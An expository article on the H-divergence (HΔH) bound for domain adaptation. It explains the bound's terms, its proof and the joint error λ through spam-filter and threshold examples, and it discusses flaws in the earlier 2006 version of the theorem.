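# The H-divergence bound on target error and its joint-error term

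## The problem and the inequality

Domain adaptation deals with a mismatch between the data used to train a classifier and the data people later use it on. Ordinary learning theory assumes that training examples and future examples come from the same distribution, and shows that a classifier's error on a large enough training sample is then close to its true error. When the distributions differ, this guarantee no longer holds, and a classifier with almost no training error may do badly in use. Between 2006 and 2010, Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and several co-authors proved an inequality for this case. It bounds a classifier's error on the new data by the sum of its error on the old data, a measure of how much the inputs have changed, and the combined error of the single classifier that does best on both. Nobody can compute that combined error without labels from the new data, a fact central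 to much later work.

The first paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), opens with the example of a spam filter, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) use again in *A theory of learning from different domains*. A mail provider has a large collection of messages that its current users have marked as spam or as wanted mail. It also has a new user's messages, none of them marked, and wants a filter that works for her. Both papers suppose that users largely agree on what spam is, but each user receives a different mix of mail. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* by Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) gives a version with one user and two mailboxes. Someone trains a filter at work, copies its settings to a computer at home, and finds personal letters in the spam folder, because nearly everything the filter learned from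 was professional correspondence.

Many problems in language processing are like this, because labelled text tends to exist for only a few genres. In the 2006 experiments, the labelled data were *Wall Street Journal* sentences annotated with parts of speech, and the task was to tag biomedical abstracts.

### Definitions

Let X be the set of possible inputs, here all possible messages. A domain consists of a probability distribution D over X and a labelling function f that gives each input a number between 0 and 1. The current users make up the source domain, with distribution D_S and labelling function f_S. The new user is the target domain, with D_T and f_T.

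The number f(x) is the probability that x has the label 1, here "spam". It is 0 or 1 when the label is certain, and a fraction when it is not. If seven in ten recipients of a newsletter mark it as spam, then f(x) = 0.7 for that newsletter. Fractions also arise when the classifier receives only a summary of each message. For example, a filter that uses word counts receives the same input for two messages that contain the same words in a different order, even if only one is spam.

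A hypothesis h is a classifier, a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every input. Its source error is the probability that it disagrees with the label on a random source input:

ε_S(h) = E_{x∼D_S} |h(x) − f_S(x)|

The target error ε_T(h) is the same expression with D_T and f_T. On the newsletter with f(x) = 0.7, a hypothesis that answers "spam" contributes 0.3 to the error, the chance that the label is 0. No hypothesis can do better on this message, so noisy labels limit how low either error can go.

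The learner picks h from a hypothesis class H that the developer fixes beforehand. One common choice is the class of linear classifiers, which add up weighted word counts and output "spam" when the total exceeds a threshold. The usual measure of a class's flexibility is its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can split three points that don't lie on one line in all eight ways but can't split any set of four points in all sixteen. Linear classifiers on n features have VC dimension n + 1. Ben-David and colleagues kept the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs in their experiments on product reviews, which gives a VC dimension of 1,601.

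VC dimension matters because it controls how far a sample can mislead a learner. In the ordinary setting with one distribution, as Redko and colleagues state the classical result, a class of VC dimension v and a random sample of m labelled examples satisfy the following with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H:

true error ≤ training error + √( (4/m) · ( v ln(2em/v) + ln(4/δ) ) )

where e is the base of the natural logarithm. For v = 1,601, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 labelled messages the square root comes to about 0.61, and it takes some ten million messages to bring it down to 0.08. Bounds of this type have to cover every distribution that might have produced the data, and they pay for that in looseness even before anyone changes the domain.

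### The bound

For every hypothesis h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

The source error ε_S(h) is how often the filter errs on mail to the current users, and the provider can estimate it from the messages they have labelled. The HΔH-divergence d_HΔH is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between the pair's probability of disagreeing on a source message and on a target message. The provider can estimate it from unlabelled mail from both domains. The joint error λ is the smallest value of ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′) for any single classifier h′ in H. Because this sum includes the target error, estimating λ requires labelled mail from the new user, which the provider does not have in this setting.

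An invented example shows how the terms combine. Each message has a single score, and H contains the filters that label a message spam when its score exceeds some threshold. The current users' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and these users count everything above 5 as spam. The new user's scores are spread evenly from 2 to 12, and she counts everything above 6 as spam. Two filters disagree on the scores between their thresholds. The source and target probabilities of such an interval differ by at most 0.2, so half the divergence is 0.2. The interval from 0 to 2 reaches this maximum because it contains a fifth of the source mail and none of the target mail. Thresholds between 5 and 6 have the lowest combined source and target error, which is 0.1, so λ = 0.1. A provider that trains on the source alone will choose a threshold of 5, with source error 0. The bound then limits the target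 error to 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The actual target error is 0.1, from the messages that score between 5 and 6.

The excess of 0.2 is the divergence term, which covers pairs of filters unrelated to the one the provider chose. If the new user's scores had the same distribution as everyone else's, the divergence would be 0, and the bound and the target error would both be 0.1.

### What kind of guarantee it is

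The inequality holds for all hypotheses in H at once. The provider needs this because it chooses its filter after looking at the data, and a guarantee for one filter fixed in advance would not cover that choice. The bound also applies however h was trained, as long as h belongs to H.

The divergence and λ depend only on the two domains and H, so they are the same for every h. Only the source error changes from one hypothesis to another, so two hypotheses with equal source error get the same bound on target error, however differently they behave on the target. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give an example in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A network learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, and then receives photographs in which that pixel is yellow. One classifier uses only the animal. Another gives the same answer as the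 first when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. The two have equal source error because they agree on every photograph with a red pixel, but they disagree on every photograph with a yellow one.

Suppose H contains both classifiers. Both have source error 0, so the right-hand side of the inequality is the same for each. It must be at least 1, because the second classifier is wrong on every target photograph. The joint error λ is 0, since the classifier that uses the animal is right in both domains, so the bound is this large only because the divergence is at its maximum of 2. An upper bound of 1 on an error rate is vacuous, yet hardly anyone would expect a real network to fail in this way.

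Aaronson and colleagues conclude that the bound is informative only under an overly strong condition, which the cases people care about almost never meet. This seems a largely fair judgement of the bound's usefulness, at least for rich hypothesis classes, though the inequality itself still holds. The example also shows that sharper mathematics alone would not help, because any guarantee that holds for every h in H and depends on h only through its source error must give 1 here. A better guarantee requires some reason to prefer the first classifier to the second, and Aaronson and colleagues use a preference for classifiers that depend on few features.

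The bound is a worst-case statement, so a small right-hand side guarantees a small target error, but the target error can be anything when the right-hand side is large.

The bound is also relative to a benchmark, the best joint classifier in H, whose combined error is λ. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) assume that the examples from each domain are independent draws from that domain's distribution, but they assume nothing about how the domains are related, so f_S and f_T can be any two functions. These assumptions are too weak to give an absolute limit on the target error. For example, the new user might want exactly the messages that everyone else calls spam. If her mail had the same distribution as theirs, a filter with source error 0.02 would have target error 0.98, and no amount of source data would reveal this. When the best joint classifier does well in both domains, λ is small, and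 the target error of any h can exceed its source error by little more than half the divergence. For the user in the example, every filter has a combined error of exactly 1, so λ = 1 and the inequality holds trivially because no error can exceed 1.

Much of the other work on the problem assumes covariate shift, meaning that the input distributions differ but the probability of each label given the input is the same in both domains. For the spam filter, a given message would be equally likely to be spam whoever receives it. The 2006 paper made this assumption, with one labelling rule for both domains, and also assumed that λ was small, while the 2010 paper allows the labelling rule to differ between domains.

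Neither covariate shift nor a small λ implies the other. In the example with scores, a message that scores 5.5 is spam for the current users and wanted mail for the new one, so covariate shift fails, but λ is only 0.1. Suppose instead that all users agree that messages scoring from 5 to 10 are spam and messages scoring above 10 are not. Covariate shift then holds. A threshold of 5 fits the source mail perfectly because none of it scores above 10, but it misclassifies every target message that does. If most of the new user's mail scores above 10 and the rest scores between 5 and 10, no threshold has low error on both domains, so λ is large.

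### Publication history

The bound's distance measure comes from *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (2004), in which Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke compared a fixed window of earlier data with a sliding window of the latest data to detect when the process behind a stream changes. They needed a distance between distributions that could be estimated from samples of moderate size, so they used the largest change in probability over a chosen family of sets. In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer, Koby Crammer and Fernando Pereira applied this idea to domain adaptation and proved the first bound, with the divergence d_H, which uses the sets that single classifiers in H pick out. In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2007), Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues replaced d_H with ½ d_HΔH, which they described as a small correction to the earlier theorem. They also gave each domain its own labelling function and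 extended the theory to learners that train on a mixture of source labels and a few target labels. (Redko and colleagues date these two conference papers 2007 and 2008, so both sets of dates appear in the literature.) The 2010 journal article combines the two papers and has become the standard reference. Its theorem uses the divergence between two finite samples, with an allowance for sampling error, and the inequality above appears as a line of the proof. Recent work still uses this version. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) takes it as the starting point for a new error bound, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, presents it as the "cleanest mathematical entry point" to adaptation.

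## Divergence measured by a class of classifiers

The divergence term in the bound compares source and target inputs only on certain sets, those where two classifiers in H disagree. A cruder bound, which Ben-David and colleagues prove first in the 2010 article, compares them on every set, and its faults explain the restriction. For any hypothesis h,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + min{ E_{x∼D_S} |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, E_{x∼D_T} |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| }

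The distance d_1 is the total variation distance, also known as the L1 distance:

d_1(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup_B |Pr_{D_S}[B] − Pr_{D_T}[B]|

Here B ranges over all measurable sets, meaning sets that have a probability. The supremum, written "sup", is the largest value of the gap, or the limit the gap approaches if there is no largest value. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never produce the same input. Many authors leave out the factor 2.

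The proof starts from the source error of h and first replaces the source labels with the target labels, keeping the source inputs. This changes the error by at most the average absolute difference between f_S and f_T over source inputs. The proof then replaces the source inputs with target inputs, keeping the target labels. This changes the error by at most d_1, because |h(x) − f_T(x)| always lies between 0 and 1. Half of d_1 would be enough, so the theorem is looser than it needs to be. Making the replacements in the other order gives the average over target inputs instead, so the bound can use the smaller of the two averages.

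In the earlier example with spam scores, the largest gap over all sets is again 0.2, so d_1 = 0.4, and the labelling functions differ on a tenth of the mail in each domain. For the threshold at 5, the theorem's bound is 0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, or 0.3 with the halved distance, the same as the HΔH bound. Under covariate shift the last term is 0, and no remaining term needs target labels. The crude bound would then be preferable to the one with λ if we could evaluate d_1.

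Ben-David and colleagues object to d_1 on two grounds. The first is that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples when the distributions may be anything. Suppose we draw two samples of 1,000 numbers from the same continuous distribution. With probability 1 the samples have no number in common, so the set of numbers in the first sample contains all of that sample and none of the second. The distance between the samples is therefore 2, although the distance between the distributions is 0. Kifer and colleagues cite a result by Batu and co-authors that applies to any method of estimation. For inputs with n possible values, any method will very probably fail to distinguish some pairs of distributions that are at least 1/3 apart, unless the samples have on the order of n^(2/3) points. If a filter records only whether each of 1,600 words is present, there are 2^1600 possible inputs,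 and the required sample size is around 2^1067.

The other objection is that d_1 counts differences that could not lead any classifier in H into error. Kifer and colleagues mention distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. Suppose the source is uniform on [0, 1] and the target is uniform on the same interval with those numbers removed. The removed set has probability 0.1 under the source and 0 under the target, so d_1 = 0.2, but a classifier that compares x with a threshold would behave almost identically on the two distributions. Using a less sensitive distance, such as an L_p norm with p > 1, doesn't solve the problem. Kifer and colleagues point out that distributions can be close in such a norm and still have no inputs in common. For example, uniform distributions on two separate sets of 20,000 points are only 0.01 apart in the L2 norm.

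### From single classifiers to pairs

The remedy is to let B range over a smaller family of sets. Each classifier picks out the set of inputs that it labels 1, and the H-divergence compares the distributions on those sets:

d_H(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup_{h∈H} |Pr_{D_S}[h(x) = 1] − Pr_{D_T}[h(x) = 1]|

The H-divergence is the distance Kifer and colleagues introduced, with the family of sets taken from H. They meant the sets to be ones that matter to a user, such as circles or rectangles on a map for someone who monitors the environment. When the sets are one-sided intervals on a line, half of d_H is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. The H-divergence never exceeds d_1, and samples of moderate size are enough to estimate it when H has finite VC dimension.

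A bound on error has to control the sets on which classifiers are wrong, however, and these are generally different from the sets that classifiers label 1. If some h′ in H gave the true labels, h would err exactly where h and h′ disagree. The class HΔH collects these disagreements. For every pair h, h′ in H it contains the function

g(x) = h(x) ⊕ h′(x)

where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which equals 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The HΔH-divergence applies the previous definition to this new class:

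d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup_{h,h′∈H} |Pr_{D_S}[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_{D_T}[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|

In the ninth-digit example, with threshold classifiers, d_HΔH is two billionths, against 0.2 for d_1.

Write ε_S(h, h′) for the probability that h and h′ disagree on a source input, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same probability on a target input. Lemma 3 of the 2010 article says that for all h and h′ in H,

|ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

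The lemma follows from the definition because its right-hand side is the supremum of its left-hand side over all pairs of classifiers in H. This also means that no smaller constant holds for every pair. For example, if two filters disagree on 1% of source messages and half the divergence is 0.05, they disagree on at most 6% of target messages, whatever the true labels are. The proof of the full bound applies the lemma to h and the best joint classifier, rather than to h and the true labelling function, because the true labelling function need not belong to H.

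### Why the H-divergence is not enough

An example shows that d_H cannot do this. Each input is a pair of binary features (x1, x2), and H contains the four classifiers x1, x2 and their negations. The label is x2 in both domains.

| Input | Source probability | Target probability | h = x1 | Label = x2 | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 11 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
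| 01 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 10 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | yes |

Every classifier in H outputs 1 on one of the two source inputs and on one of the two target inputs, so d_H = 0. The joint error λ is also 0, because x2 labels every input correctly. But the classifier x1 has source error 0 and target error 1. The set on which x1 and x2 disagree has source probability 0 and target probability 1, so ½ d_HΔH = 1. The bound with d_HΔH gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which equals the target error of x1.

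The main theorem in Ben-David and colleagues' 2006 paper has d_H where later versions have ½ d_HΔH. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, which vanishes as the sample grows, the bound is ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_H + λ. The example satisfies the theorem's assumptions, including a single labelling rule for both domains, but substituting its values into the bound gives 1 ≤ 0, so the theorem is false as printed.

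The mistake is in the step of the proof that uses d_H to bound the difference between the source and target probabilities of the set where h and the best joint classifier disagree. d_H covers only the sets that single classifiers in H pick out, and none of the four classifiers picks out {01, 10}. The step would be valid if H contained the exclusive or of any two of its members. The class of parity functions, which test whether a chosen group of bits contains an odd number of 1s, has this property, but the class of linear classifiers does not.

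The failure also occurs with a larger H. Let the source be uniform on the two quarters of a disc centred at the origin where x1 and x2 have the same sign, and let the target be uniform on the other two. Let H contain all linear classifiers in the plane. The source and target probabilities of a half-plane differ by at most about 0.295, so d_H is about 0.59. If the label is 1 when x2 > 0, then λ = 0, and the classifier that outputs 1 when x1 > 0 again has source error 0 and target error 1. The 2006 theorem would limit its target error to 0.59.

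Blitzer and colleagues corrected the statement the following year, and the 2010 version is sound. However, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) still quotes the 2006 theorem with d_H to motivate its method, which trains a network to produce features from which a second classifier cannot tell source inputs from target inputs. The theorem as quoted does not justify this method. In the example with four inputs, no classifier in H can tell the domains apart better than chance, yet the classifier x1 is wrong on every target input. The method may still work well for other reasons, particularly when the second classifier is a network that can learn an exclusive or.

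With threshold classifiers the two divergences are closer together. Let the source be uniform on [0, 1] and the target uniform on [0.25, 0.75], and let each classifier output 1 above its threshold. The probability of falling below a threshold differs between the domains by at most 0.25, for example at 0.25, where a quarter of the source lies below the threshold and none of the target does. Two classifiers disagree on the interval between their thresholds. The probability of falling in such an interval differs by at most 0.5, as it does for the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, which contains half of the source and all of the target. Doubling these maximum differences gives d_H = 0.5 and d_HΔH = 1.

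Suppose the true threshold is 0.75 and the learner has chosen 0.25. The source error is 0.5 and the target error is 1. The difference equals ½ d_HΔH, while ½ d_H is only 0.25. The 2006 theorem happens to hold for thresholds because it adds the whole of d_H. An interval is the difference between two threshold sets, so the gap on an interval is at most d_H, which is twice the largest gap on a threshold set.

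### How the value depends on the class

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which the HΔH-divergence is far more informative than total variation. The inputs lie on a circle, and the classifiers are straight lines through its centre, with one side labelled 1. The source is the lower-right quarter of the circle, and the target is the upper-left quarter, directly opposite. Any two classifiers disagree on a pair of opposite wedges, so they disagree equally often on the source and the target. The HΔH-divergence is therefore 0, even though the two quarters share no inputs and d_1 is at its maximum of 2. If one of these lines gives the true labels, any of these classifiers with no source error also has no target error.

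The divergence is at its maximum for a target on the neighbouring, upper-right quarter, because a vertical and a horizontal line can agree on the whole source and disagree on this whole target. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, is larger for the opposite quarter because that quarter is farther away, so it ranks the two targets in the wrong order. Ben-David and colleagues make a similar comparison with the Rényi divergence, which is infinite when the two distributions cover different regions. The HΔH-divergence is large only when classifiers also disagree in those regions.

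The divergence depends on the hypothesis class, as Redko and colleagues point out. Suppose the lines on the circle no longer have to pass through the centre. Some lines then miss the circle and give every input the same label. A classifier h disagrees with the constant classifier 0 exactly where h outputs 1, so HΔH now includes every set that a single classifier labels 1. One of these sets is a half-plane that contains the source quarter and none of the opposite quarter, so the divergence between the two quarters rises from 0 to 2.

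d_H is a lower bound on d_HΔH, as Ben-David and colleagues treat it in their experiments, when the class contains a constant classifier. Linear classes usually do. Without one, the bound can fail. Lines through the centre include no constant classifier, and for the opposite quarters they give a d_H of 2 and a d_HΔH of 0.

Adding classifiers to H can raise the HΔH-divergence but never lower it. If H contains every measurable classifier, every measurable set is a disagreement set, and d_HΔH equals d_1. Making H small does not necessarily tighten the bound, because the best joint classifier may then have a higher combined error on the source and target.

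### Labels and the direction of transfer

Because d_HΔH does not depend on the labels, it must allow for every labelling that H could produce. Suppose the true threshold in the threshold example is 0.5. A classifier with source error 0.01 then has target error 0.02, since the target is twice as dense as the source around 0.5. The bound gives 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. The 0.5 is half the divergence and comes from the pair of thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75, but with this true threshold no classifier's error differs between the domains by more than 0.25. Some later measures remove this slack by fixing one classifier in each pair at the true labelling function, which requires knowledge of the labels.

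The divergence is also symmetric. Exchanging source and target changes neither d_HΔH nor λ, even when transfer is easy in one direction and hard in the other. Dong and colleagues show this with another example on the circle. H contains the lines through the centre that tilt at most 45° from the vertical, with the right-hand side labelled 1. One domain is the top and bottom arcs of the circle, within 45° of the vertical, and the other is the left and right arcs. Every line in H crosses the top and bottom arcs but not the left and right arcs.

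When the source is the top and bottom arcs and the target is the left and right arcs, the learner can determine the exact tilt of the true line from the source labels, but every classifier in H already labels the target correctly. When the domains are swapped, the source labels are the same for every line in H, so the learner can't use them to infer the tilt, which determines the target labels. Dong and colleagues calculate that, for a true line drawn at random from H, the best possible learner has an average target error of 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

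They report an HΔH-divergence of ½ in both directions, using a definition without the factor 2. That is the largest gap when one classifier in the pair is the vertical line. Over all pairs the largest gap is 1, because lines tilted 45° to the left and 45° to the right disagree on the whole of the top and bottom arcs. With the factor 2, d_HΔH is 2. The printed example also swaps the two pairs of arcs, so the direction it calls easy is the hard one. Neither error affects the argument, because the divergence is the same in both directions under either calculation. For a classifier with no source error, the bound on target error is 1 in both directions. The target error can reach 1 in the hard direction, if the true line tilts fully one way and the learned line fully the other, but it is always 0 in the easy direction.

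Some of this symmetry is avoidable. An upper bound on target error only requires that disagreements not be much more common on the target than on the source, so the proof still works with the supremum of ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′), without the absolute value. In the circle example, this one-sided quantity is 0 in the easy direction and 1 in the hard one. But the change makes no difference for a class that contains the negation of each of its members, as linear classes usually do. Negating h′ turns the set where h and h′ disagree into its complement, which reverses the sign of the gap, so the one-sided and two-sided suprema are equal.

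Hanneke and Kpotufe had raised the objection earlier, using thresholds on a line, in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020). *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) extends it to symmetric distances in general, including total variation and the Wasserstein distance. Both works use a "transfer exponent" instead. In the version that Dong and colleagues state, where both domains share a labelling function, the exponent is a number γ > 0 for which some constant C satisfies

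ε_T(h)^γ ≤ C · ε_S(h) for every h in H

A smaller exponent means easier transfer. Up to constants, n source examples are about as useful as n^(1/γ) target examples, so with γ = 2, 10,000 source examples are about as useful as 100 target examples. The exponent can be below 1, for instance when the source has more of its inputs near the true decision boundary than the target does, and source examples are then more useful than target examples. In the hard direction of the circle example, no finite exponent exists, because some classifiers have source error 0 and positive target error.

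The exponent depends on the true labels, so unlabelled samples alone do not determine it. It can also be the same for two sources whose HΔH-divergences from the target differ. Dong and colleagues give an example with thresholds between −1 and 1 and a target uniform on [−1, 1]. The first source is uniform on [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2] and the second on [−2, −½] ∪ [½, 2]. The second overlaps the target and is more informative about it, but the exponent is infinite for both. In contrast, ½ d_HΔH is 1 for the first source and 2/3 for the second.

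## The error of the best joint classifier and the proof that uses it

The HΔH-divergence does not depend on labels, so it cannot register a change in how people label their inputs. That change enters the bound through the joint error λ. Ben-David and colleagues define the ideal joint hypothesis h* as the classifier in H with the smallest combined error on the two domains, and λ as that combined error:

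h* = argmin_{h∈H} ( ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) )

λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*)

A classifier's error on an equal mix of labelled source and target examples is the average of its errors on the two domains, so ½λ is the lowest error that any classifier in H can achieve on the mix. Finding h* would take labels from both domains, but the proof only needs h* to exist. If several classifiers tie for the minimum, any of them can serve as h*. If none attains it, the proof can use classifiers whose combined source and target error is arbitrarily close to λ.

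λ is at most 1 whenever H contains some classifier and its negation. Their errors add up to 1 in each domain, so their combined errors add up to 2, and one of the two has a combined error of 1 or less.

### The proof

Apart from Lemma 3, which limits how far a pair's rate of disagreement can differ between the domains, the proof uses only the triangle inequality for classification error. For any three functions with values between 0 and 1, and for either domain's inputs,

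ε(f1, f3) ≤ ε(f1, f2) + ε(f2, f3)

This holds because |f1(x) − f3(x)| ≤ |f1(x) − f2(x)| + |f2(x) − f3(x)| at every input x, and averaging over inputs preserves the inequality. The proof uses it twice. On the target, h* is the middle function, between h and the target labels. On the source, the labelling function f_S is the middle function, between h and h*:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)

≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

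≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

= ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

The first line holds because if h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong there too or the two classifiers disagree. The second replaces the rate at which they disagree on the target with the rate at which they disagree on the source, and adds ½ d_HΔH because, by Lemma 3, the two rates differ by at most that much. The third uses the fact that when two classifiers disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. The source and target errors of h* then add up to λ.

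Suppose h* errs on 2% of source mail and 3% of target mail, the provider's filter errs on 4% of source mail, and half the divergence is 0.05. The filter and h* then disagree on at most 6% of source mail. Adding half the divergence, they disagree on at most 11% of target mail. Adding h*'s 3% error on target mail, the filter errs on at most 14% of it.

Any other classifier h′ in H could replace h*, and the bound would then contain ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′) instead of λ. Choosing h* minimizes this sum. The classifier must belong to H because Lemma 3 covers only pairs from H. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) traces λ to these triangle inequalities and shows that using the labelling functions f_S and f_T as the intermediate functions avoids it. The divergence then controls the step from source to target only if the labelling functions are close enough to H.

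Ben-David and colleagues remark that λ has this form because classification error satisfies the triangle inequality, and that other losses lead to other forms. Squared error, for example, satisfies only (a − c)² ≤ 2(a − b)² + 2(b − c)². The same argument then bounds the target error by 4ε_S(h) + 2ε_T(h*) + 4ε_S(h*), plus twice the largest difference in squared disagreement between the domains. The two errors of h* no longer have equal weight, and the source error of h is multiplied by four.

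### Where the proof loses

An identity from Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *An Improvement to the Domain Adaptation Bound in a PAC-Bayesian context*, shows exactly how much each inequality gives away. When two classifiers disagree on an input whose label is 0 or 1, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. In either domain, therefore,

ε(h) + ε(h*) = ε(h, h*) + 2 Pr[h and h* both err]

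Germain and colleagues average this identity over random pairs of classifiers, and obtain a bound whose counterpart to λ vanishes when the domains are identical. Applied to h and h*, the identity shows that the bound exceeds the target error of h by exactly

2 Pr_T[h* errs and h does not] + 2 Pr_S[h and h* both err] + ( ½ d_HΔH − [ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)] )

The term with Pr_S is the amount by which shared mistakes on the source loosen the bound. When h and h* are both wrong on a source input, they agree there, but the bound adds both errors as if they disagreed. The term with Pr_T is the looseness from target inputs where h is right and h* is wrong, because the bound counts the errors of h* there as possible errors of h.

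The expression in parentheses arises because the divergence uses the worst pair of classifiers in H, while the proof needs only the pair (h, h*). In the earlier example with a source uniform on [0, 1], a target uniform on [0.25, 0.75] and a true threshold of 0.5, the bound was 0.51 for a classifier with target error 0.02. That classifier and h* disagree on 1% of source inputs and 2% of target inputs, so replacing source disagreement with target disagreement adds only 0.01, but the bound adds 0.5 for this step.

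These losses can be small even when the target error is very high. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the source is uniform on [0, 1] and the target is uniform on a short interval at its right end. Let that interval be [0.95, 1]. In both domains, points between 0.85 and 0.95 have label 0 and all others have label 1. Each classifier outputs 1 below its threshold and 0 above it. The best source classifier has its threshold at 0.85, with source error 0.05 and target error 1. The best joint classifier has its threshold at 1, with source error 0.10 and target error 0, so λ = 0.10. Half the divergence is 0.95, so the bound allows target error to exceed source error by 1.05. For the best source classifier, the actual excess is 0.95. The allowed and actual excess converge as the target interval shrinks.

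The definition of λ also gives a lower bound on target error. Since h* has the smallest combined error in H, every h satisfies ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ λ. Together with the upper bound this gives

λ − ε_S(h) ≤ ε_T(h) ≤ λ + ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

If a classifier has no source error and the divergence is small, its target error is close to λ. So λ is a close estimate of the error the provider wants to know, as well as an allowance for the worst case.

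### What the joint error contains

λ combines at least three different kinds of difficulty, and its value alone doesn't tell them apart. In each of the following examples, the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] in both domains, so the divergence is 0. H contains the classifiers that output 1 above a threshold between 0 and 1.

Suppose the labeling rule differs between the domains, so that the label is 1 above 0.4 in the source and above 0.6 in the target. A classifier with its threshold at t, between these values, has source error t − 0.4 and target error 0.6 − t. These sum to 0.2 for every such t, and thresholds outside this range give a larger sum, so λ = 0.2. The source-optimal classifier, with t = 0.4, has source error 0 and target error 0.2. The bound adds the source error of 0, the divergence of 0 and λ = 0.2, which equals the target error exactly.

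The bound is less accurate for classifiers with lower target error. Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the target error from 0.2 to 0 but raises the source error by 0.2, so the bound rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

Now suppose the domains are identical and the correct threshold is 0.5, but random label noise makes 10% of the labels wrong. The classifier with its threshold at 0.5 has error 0.10 in each domain, and no classifier does better, so λ = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The bound for this classifier is 0.10 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.30, three times its target error, even though there is no adaptation problem. If a third of the labels were wrong, the bound would reach 1, which no error rate can exceed anyway. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, object to λ partly for this reason, calling the bound "very conservative" because λ contains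 errors from both domains.

A limited hypothesis class can also make λ positive. Suppose the domains are still identical and the labels have no noise, but the label is 1 only between 0.45 and 0.55. No threshold classifier can express this rule. The best one outputs 0 everywhere and has error 0.10 in each domain, so λ is again 0.20 and the bound is again 0.30.

These difficulties respond differently to a change of H. If the developer adds classifiers that output 1 on an interval, λ falls to 0 in the last example and stays at 0.20 in the other two. A classifier must give the same answer to an input whichever domain it comes from, which sets a floor that no enlargement of H can lower. If p_S and p_T are the densities of the two input distributions, the floor is

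∫ min{ p_S f_S + p_T f_T , p_S (1 − f_S) + p_T (1 − f_T) } dx

The first expression in the braces is the joint error from predicting 0 at x, and the second is the joint error from predicting 1. Label noise contributes to the lower bound on joint error wherever either domain has inputs. Disagreement between the domains' labels contributes only where both have inputs, since elsewhere a flexible classifier can fit each domain's labels separately.

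Different thresholds and label noise together raise λ by less than the sum of their separate effects. If the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6 and each domain also has 10% label noise, λ is 0.36 rather than 0.40. Between the thresholds, any prediction has a combined error of 1 with or without the noise, so only noise on the remaining four fifths of the inputs raises λ.

### Quantities that resemble λ

λ is the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Writers on domain adaptation often describe it inaccurately as the difference between the labelling functions, or as the lowest error any classifier can achieve on the target. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the source is uniform on [−1, 0], with label 1 above −½, and the target is uniform on [1, 2], with label 1 below 3/2. The two labelling functions differ, but a classifier that outputs 1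 between −½ and 3/2 is right everywhere in both domains, so λ = 0 for a class that contains such intervals.

| Example | λ | Average difference between labelling functions | Lowest target error in H | Source disagreement between best source and best target classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Identical domains, 10% noise | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical domains, rule outside H | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
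| Separate domains, interval classifiers | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5, depending on the choice among ties |

**The average difference between labelling functions** is the last term of the crude bound with total variation. It does not depend on H, and it is 0 when the two labelling functions are the same, even if they are noisy. When the input distributions are also the same, λ is at least as large as this difference, because the triangle inequality gives ε(h, f_S) + ε(h, f_T) ≥ E|f_S(x) − f_T(x)| for every h. In that case, λ equals the difference if either labelling function belongs to H, as in the first row of the table. Ben-David and colleagues make a similar observation about an earlier bound by Crammer and co-authors, whose measure of label error is equivalent to λ when the true target function belongs to H.

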